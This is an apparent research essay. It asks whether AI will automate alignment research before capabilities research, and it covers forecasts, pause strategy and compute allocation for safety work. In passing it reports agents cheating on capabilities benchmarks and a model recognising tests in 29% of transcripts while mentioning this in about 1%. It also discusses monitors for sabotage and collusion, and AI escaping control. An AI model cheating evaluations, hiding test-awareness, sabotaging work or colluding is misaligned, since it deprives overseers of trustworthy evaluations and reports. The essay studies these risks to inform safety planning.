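He expects research automation to look much the same in most fields, but he expects the timing of pipelines to vary a lot, because people have designed much better procedures in some fields than in others. The differences between areas that Wehner describes are therefore more relevant to pipelines than to open-ended research. Testing and monitoring could speed up early if somebody built the pipelines, even before AI had good research ideas. The objection that one general advance would help every field is much stronger for open-ended research.

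Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures falls between the two. The AIs doing the research chose their own methods, but mostly refined published techniques and used benchmarks people had already built.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) forecasts when AI will automate different kinds of alignment work. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all clearly specified technical work, such as implementing a method from a paper, within 6 to 12 months. He expected open-ended work with known methods to be harder. AI might roughly double people's productivity at turning a vague concern into a precise question, but he expected no sudden improvement in the next 18 months (until about September 2027). He thought judging which research directions matter would be automated last.

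The later experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits this order fairly well. Their agents did all the engineering but made poor decisions about which approaches to pursue. Africa's categories put capabilities research first only if alignment research needs more of the skills that AI acquires late, because capabilities research also needs people to choose directions. Africa thinks finding precise questions is the main bottleneck in most of his own team's projects.

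Africa's dates for longer tasks may be too late, even on his own assumptions. He started from METR's estimate that the best models could do 14.5-hour tasks and assumed that this length would double every 129 days. That gives about 43 hours by October 2026, which he describes as roughly two days. But METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person, so 43 hours is a full working week. Africa didn't expect models to do tasks of about a week until mid-2027.

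Africa also guessed that well-defined theoretical work would lag behind experiments by 6 to 12 months, partly because models did less well on hard mathematics. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, up from about 10% a few months earlier. This rapid progress weakens the case for a long lag in proving theorems, but not necessarily in deciding which theorems matter for alignment.

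### Forecasts that treat AI research as one field

Most other forecasts don't separate alignment from capabilities. For example, Wehner cites a study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would go three times faster by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what appears to be the same study and adds that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects.

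*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 transcripts. That fear is close to expecting automated alignment research to come second, but it also covers laws and institutions adapting too slowly, so the interviews don't settle the order either.

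The interviews have some bearing on Wehner's weights. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of them and data in five, which fits his decision to give compute much more weight. Fifteen researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which would make feedback more important than creativity. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and AI has improved a lot since the interviews.

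Lermen (2026) addresses the order in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, arguing that automation favours capabilities research because its results are easier to score and alignment has unresolved conceptual questions. He gives no probability. He overstates one of his reasons, that a model can't fake high performance, since agents have repeatedly cheated on capabilities benchmarks. He has better evidence that good results on alignment tests can mislead. Anthropic found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%.

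Two mathematical models from autumn 2026 have separate terms for capabilities and safety research, but their numbers are assumptions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a company starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities research and 5% on safety research. With the same compute, capabilities research becomes ten times faster between two milestones: AI automating machine-learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Going from the first milestone to the second takes 18 months at full speed.

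*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same tenfold gain. With growing compute, capabilities research becomes 28 times faster. Putting all of a company's compute into safety research would increase safety's share 20-fold, but under the assumed formula, 0.5 + 0.5√20, learning would be only about 2.7 times faster. The paper takes its main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and states that they are not estimates. Such models can help people compare policies, but they can't predict which kind of research will be automated first, because the speed of each field is an input.

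There seems to be no prediction market or large survey on whether automated alignment research or automated capabilities research will arrive first. Readers of Wehner's forum post could rate how much they agreed that most capabilities areas would speed up tenfold before most safety areas. One commenter chose 60% agreement, which isn't the same as a 60% probability. Wehner wanted to create prediction markets but found it difficult to write questions with clear resolution criteria. A market on a tenfold speed-up in alignment would need an agreed measure of alignment progress, which researchers don't have.

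Forecasters could instead predict narrower results, such as how well AI will do on matched safety and capabilities tasks. But Chan and colleagues note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so forecasters would first need more tests for areas such as interpretability and red teaming.

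## What each order implies for plans that rely on AI

The plan to automate alignment research needs each generation of AI to help people align the next one before anyone relies on it. Wehner imagines two worlds in which this plan has very different results.

In the dangerous scenario, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster from 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032 because it depends on new concepts and lacks clear feedback. In the safer scenario, AI speeds up alignment research in 2030, while capabilities research stays at its old pace until 2032 because it needs more chips. Researchers therefore solve major alignment problems before they urgently need the solutions.

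### How much a head start matters

Suppose alignment research in the dangerous world stays at its old pace until 2032. By then, it has made 2 years of progress, while capabilities research has made progress that would have taken 20 years at the old pace. Limiting capabilities research to three times the old pace would reduce its progress from 20 years to 6. If partial automation tripled the pace of alignment research instead, alignment would make 6 years of progress, but capabilities would still make 20.

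The last two outcomes have almost the same ratio, but they aren't equally safe. Suppose AI becomes able to escape human control after 15 years of capabilities progress, and both fields run at ten times the old pace from 2032. The last column shows how much alignment research people would have done by the time AI could escape.

| Pace from 2030 to 2032 | Capabilities progress by 2032 | Alignment progress by 2032 | Alignment progress when AI becomes dangerous |
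|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities 10×, alignment 1× | 20 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Capabilities 10×, alignment 3× | 20 years | 6 years | 4.5 years |
| Capabilities 3×, alignment 1× | 6 years | 2 years | 11 years |
| Capabilities 3×, alignment 3× | 6 years | 6 years | 15 years |
| Capabilities 1×, alignment 10× | 2 years | 20 years | 33 years |

If aligning the dangerous system takes one year of research at the old pace, people get enough research done in every row. If it takes 10 years, slowing capabilities is enough, but tripling the pace of alignment research is not. If it takes 50 years, they don't get enough done even in the safer world.

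Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think alignment work is far from done and may be too hard for people as they are now.

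The figure of 11 years may also be too optimistic. If AI can speed up alignment research only after 20 years of capabilities progress, slowing capabilities research will delay automated alignment research too. With capabilities research slowed to three times its old pace, AI would become dangerous after five years, and alignment research would have made five years of progress. That is still more than three times the progress it would make without the slowdown.

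Capabilities research is already speeding up at Anthropic. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of this number. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research, so we can't tell whether it is keeping pace.

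### When alignment research keeps up

Plans that rely on AI to do alignment research have their best chance if alignment research speeds up first. People could use automated alignment researchers for a year or two while new models still arrived at the old pace, which would leave time to check their work.

But these researchers would do their experiments on existing models, and the results would have to hold for more capable ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people shouldn't count on this. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described a DeepMind model that his team had trained to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but would write racist poems. Irving expects a much bigger change when models become more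 capable than the people supervising them, and all the existing evidence comes from before that change. So even with a long head start, people would have to keep testing their methods on each new model. They would also have to avoid using early success as a reason to build the next model sooner.

If both fields speed up tenfold together, alignment research gets as much done per generation of AI as it does now. That will be enough only if the present amount is enough. Anything that AI can't speed up will also fall further behind. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn gives the examples of physical security, a company's working habits and persuading its leaders to assign compute. If a new generation of AI took five weeks instead of a year, a six-month security upgrade would span about five generations.

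In this case the plan needs tests that are ready to run as soon as a model exists, and a rule that nobody trains the next model until every essential safeguard is in place. Waiting for the slowest safeguard would sometimes limit how fast capabilities research could go.

### When capabilities research gets ahead

If automated capabilities research arrives only slightly earlier, the plan can still work, as long as someone delays the next generation until AI can help align it. A company could do this alone if it was far enough ahead of its rivals. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company with a six-month lead can wait up to six months without falling behind.

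A six-month gap is short only if capabilities research is still fairly slow. In six months, AI makes a year of progress at twice the old pace and five years of progress at ten times the old pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If anything like that happened, a company that expected to close the gap later might not have time.

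For a pause to help, researchers must also be able to use it to remove whatever is holding automated alignment back. If AI is capable enough but lacks good tools, training data or a way for people to check its work, researchers can supply these during the pause. But if it lacks an ability that only a more capable model would have, it will still lack that ability when the pause ends. Developers would then have to improve some of the model's abilities and not others. Wehner suggests speeding up the abilities that help safety research most, such as philosophical reasoning, forecasting and working out how an AI might cause harm. Nobody knows how far developers can improve these without also improving the model's other abilities.

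The order affects when to pause AI development. People who can manage only a short pause will get more from it once AI can do useful safety work. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that an early pause might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating. He also thinks people have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

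How long a gap people can bridge depends on how long they can hold capabilities back. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer stops, and a rival with a fraction s of its compute carries on improving its algorithms at that rate. The rival will catch up after

8 × log₂(1/s) months

Algorithmic progress would make up for a rival's smaller supply of compute in about 27 months if the rival had a tenth as much as the leader, and in about 53 months if it had a hundredth. These times would halve if AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, and would be longer if the rival had too few chips for its experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for a few years by controlling chips, but that algorithmic progress might defeat a pause lasting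 decades. If automated alignment research arrived ten years after automated capabilities research, the gap would therefore probably be too long to bridge.

If the gap were that long, the plan to have each generation of AI align the next would fail. People would have to stop before AI became dangerous and look for another solution. Carlsmith suggests that helping people coordinate may take less ability than alignment research, so AI might still help verify an agreement to stop, or improve computer security, before it could help align its successors. Even limited automation of alignment experiments could produce evidence that a system was dangerous, which would make a long pause easier to justify.

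### Slowing capabilities research

Slowing capabilities helps even if AI stays bad at alignment research, because human researchers gain time too. It also lets companies use safer methods that would otherwise be uncompetitive. Irving told Reed that during a temporary pause, a developer might be able to use algorithms two to ten times slower than usual.

The main drawback of waiting is that it delays whatever safe AI could do for people. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs this delay against the risk from misaligned AI. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight we give to future generations.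 He thinks this would be easy for at least the first few years. But the calculation implies that waiting for near-certainty could be a mistake, because each further year may reduce the risk by less.

Irving is less worried about the economic cost. He thinks companies have barely begun to learn how to use existing models, so the economy could keep growing strongly even if all training of new ones stopped. He admits that people would still give up the benefits of better models.

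Competition makes slowing down difficult, though perhaps less difficult than it seems. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. The country has a strong reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country may therefore do best by matching the other, so an agreement to go slowly wouldn't require either to act against its own interests. This reasoning wouldn't persuade a government that thinks the risk is imaginary. Irving believes that fewer than ten company and political leaders could slow AI substantially if they agreed to.

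An international slowdown could cause problems of its own. Someone would have to decide when development can resume. Inspectors might need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether a new system is safe, and countries would be reluctant to show these to inspectors who might work for a rival. Enforcement could also concentrate control of AI in one country or project, and democracies could lose a lead over authoritarian states. Some critics of pauses add that alignment research would suffer, because researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. This objection is serious for failures that appear only in more capable models, but much weaker for the many problems researchers can already study.

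### New models and compute for safety researchers

Wehner suggests that a company could use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. This would delay capabilities work only briefly, but it might not achieve much either. If the old model made alignment research five times faster than it would be without AI, and the new one makes it six times faster, a month of early access adds only as much progress as researchers would make in a month without AI. Early access matters more when a new model is much better than the last, or when capabilities teams would use it to build a successor within weeks.

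A safety team can use that month well only if it has prepared. Hobbhahn describes how this might work for monitoring. Before the model is ready, researchers write tests of whether it hides its abilities, is seriously misaligned, or would secretly cooperate with an AI it was supposed to watch. They also build software for tasks such as automated red teaming. When the model arrives, they run the tests, have an AI they trust monitor it, and put it straight to work. Safety researchers would be the first to use a model that few people understood, so they would need strong security.

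People outside the companies often can't use the latest models. METR's assessment covered three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and hadn't released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include these internal models. Companies could give outside researchers early access, but each additional user makes theft or misuse of the model more likely.

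Compute reserved for safety research has to come from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research leaves capabilities research on schedule, whereas taking them from capabilities research slows it and gives safety researchers more time as well as more chips. Customers then have to wait longer for better models.

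When Gan simulated a policy of moving chips from customers to safety research, with the largest cuts early on, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version that started with a lower risk. The best policy he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on his assumptions about how much safety researchers learn from extra compute. If AI were still bad at alignment research, as in Wehner's dangerous world, extra chips might help much less. Gan also found that a company loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety research before it knows how productive that research will be, unless the research also advances capabilities.

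Outsiders would need some way to check a company's commitment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. This would work only if companies agreed on what counts as safety research, and the lack of an agreed definition was one of the problems with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

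Even a little compute could be useful for some alignment work. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives outside researchers free use of 80 A100 chips, or 13,440 chip-hours a week. Anthropic's automated researchers needed only about 75 hours of training on a newer chip to search for ways to reduce one alignment failure. Even if the older chips took five times as long, the cluster could do the training for about 35 such searches a week. But it is far too small to train frontier models.

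### Measurable problems and prepared projects

Making alignment problems measurable could speed up alignment research without more capable AI. Automated researchers can already make progress on alignment failures that have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because people can use an objective benchmark to check whether a fix worked, so a persuasive argument can't mislead them. Wehner wants researchers to build more models with known flaws, better experiments for comparing oversight methods, and simulated contests between an attacking AI and a defending one.

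Creating scores for alignment problems takes a lot of expert time and can draw attention away from problems that still have none. If half of the time in alignment research goes to measurable problems and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole field speeds up only about 1.8 times. A company might also see its scores improve and overestimate how much of the problem it had solved.

Hobbhahn wants researchers to develop measures for sorting through thousands of proposals and to work out in advance how an AI might game those measures. He also advises automating the work that other work relies on. For example, researchers should learn to measure whether a model recognises when it is being tested before they rely on tests of its alignment.

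People could also prepare research projects for AI to carry out later. If this let automated researchers start three months sooner, and they worked at ten times the old pace, alignment would gain the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Detailed proposals work best for projects that can run in parallel, because when steps must be done in sequence, the result of one often changes the next. Wehner also recommends making safety datasets and software easier for AI agents to use, training researchers to use agents, and building a benchmark of safety research tasks.

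Much of the preparation for automating alignment research may go to waste. Hobbhahn expects nearly all of it to become obsolete once AI can do safety research as well as the best human researchers, but thinks a head start of even a few months would justify the effort. Carlsmith warns that people may spend precious time automating something that would have been far easier with the next model. Software that works around one model's weaknesses is especially likely to become useless. Good research questions and records of failed experiments should remain useful for longer.

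### Which work people should do themselves

If AI will soon be able to do a year of someone's work in a week, that person should probably do something else now, unless people need the results before then. This favours two kinds of human work. One is making it safe to use the first automated researchers, such as by testing whether monitors can catch them sabotaging their work. The other is work that will be hard for AI but would let it do much more. For example, once people have defined what makes an explanation of a model's behaviour good, AI could search for explanations that fit the definition.

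This advice is hard to follow without knowing which work AI will automate last. Wehner ranks alignment theory as the research area AI is least likely to speed up soon. Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, since AI can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. Both could be partly right, since AI may learn to prove theorems well before it can judge which ones matter. Human researchers therefore seem better off choosing and defining problems than writing proofs.

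People also have good reasons to keep doing some experiments that AI could do later. Researchers often find the right concepts by working on real examples, and doing a task by hand can teach them how to automate it. Forecasts of which tasks AI will automate last are very unreliable, so moving everyone in the field into conceptual work would be a large gamble.

### Tools that speed up both fields

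Many tools for automating alignment research would also speed up capabilities research, so whether a tool helps depends on which field gains proportionally more. In the first row of the table above, alignment research makes 1.5 years of progress before AI becomes dangerous. If a tool tripled the pace of alignment research and made capabilities research 10% faster, alignment would make 4.1 years of progress (1.5 × 3 / 1.1). If the tool instead made alignment research 20% faster and capabilities research 30% faster, alignment would make only 1.4 years of progress, less than it would have made without the tool.

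Carlsmith has several replies to this objection. Safety researchers can focus on using existing AI well, which doesn't require making it more capable. They can also choose tools that are of little use for capabilities research. And companies already spend so much on capabilities that anything safety researchers add is likely to make little difference. Wehner also thinks building these tools would speed up safety research much more than capabilities research.

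The argument about spending is convincing for a minor improvement to a coding tool, but less so for a new way to train AI in research taste, which companies could copy and use throughout their capabilities research.

### Why every order may need restraint

Even if alignment research speeds up first, researchers may conclude that no available method will make the next model safe. That conclusion helps only if developers then don't build the model. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is looking for such results. He hopes that showing why an approach can't work would give companies a reason to slow down or try something else. He wants governments to slow AI development now, because he sees no strong argument that the companies' current methods will work on superintelligence.

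Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if people manage to automate alignment research, because doing a huge amount of it in a hurry while AI is improving very fast would be dangerous. He worries that companies could use the promise of automated alignment as cover for building dangerous systems, and that others might become complacent. He still thinks people should recognise the plan's merits and specify what using it responsibly would involve.

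If alignment is easy, a long slowdown would delay AI's benefits for very little extra safety. Carlsmith therefore particularly emphasizes building the ability to stop, so that governments and companies could do so if the evidence worsened. Building that ability would sacrifice much less than stopping now, but it might be useless if the evidence came too late.

He disagrees with people who think safety researchers should abandon technical work and campaign almost entirely for restraint. A pause that can last only a few years will be much more valuable if AI can do alignment research during it.

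### Alternatives to automated alignment research

Carlsmith considers several ways to solve the alignment problem without automating the research. The problem might be easy enough for a few people to solve quickly, or very capable AI might take so long to arrive that human researchers have plenty of time. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but accepts that it might take 10 to 20. According to Infobae, METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. People have little control over how hard alignment is or how quickly AI would advance by default, so counting on an easy problem or slow progress is not much of a plan.

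Governments could instead pause AI long enough for people to do the research at their own speed, or give up on superintelligence altogether. They could also use a pause to develop ways of enhancing human abilities, such as devices that connect brains to computers. Researchers with enhanced abilities might succeed where today's researchers can't, and they would probably keep human values, which developers would otherwise have to instil in an AI. But the technology could take a long time to develop, and there would be far fewer of these researchers than copies of an AI.

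Whole brain emulation (running a detailed model of a human brain on a computer) could provide researchers that people could copy and speed up like AI. Carlsmith hopes AI could help develop it, but expects most versions of this approach would still require significant restraint on AI in the meantime. He supports careful work on enhanced human labour, but thinks it would be unwise to count on emulation or a long pause, because both depend on more restraint than he is confident people can achieve.
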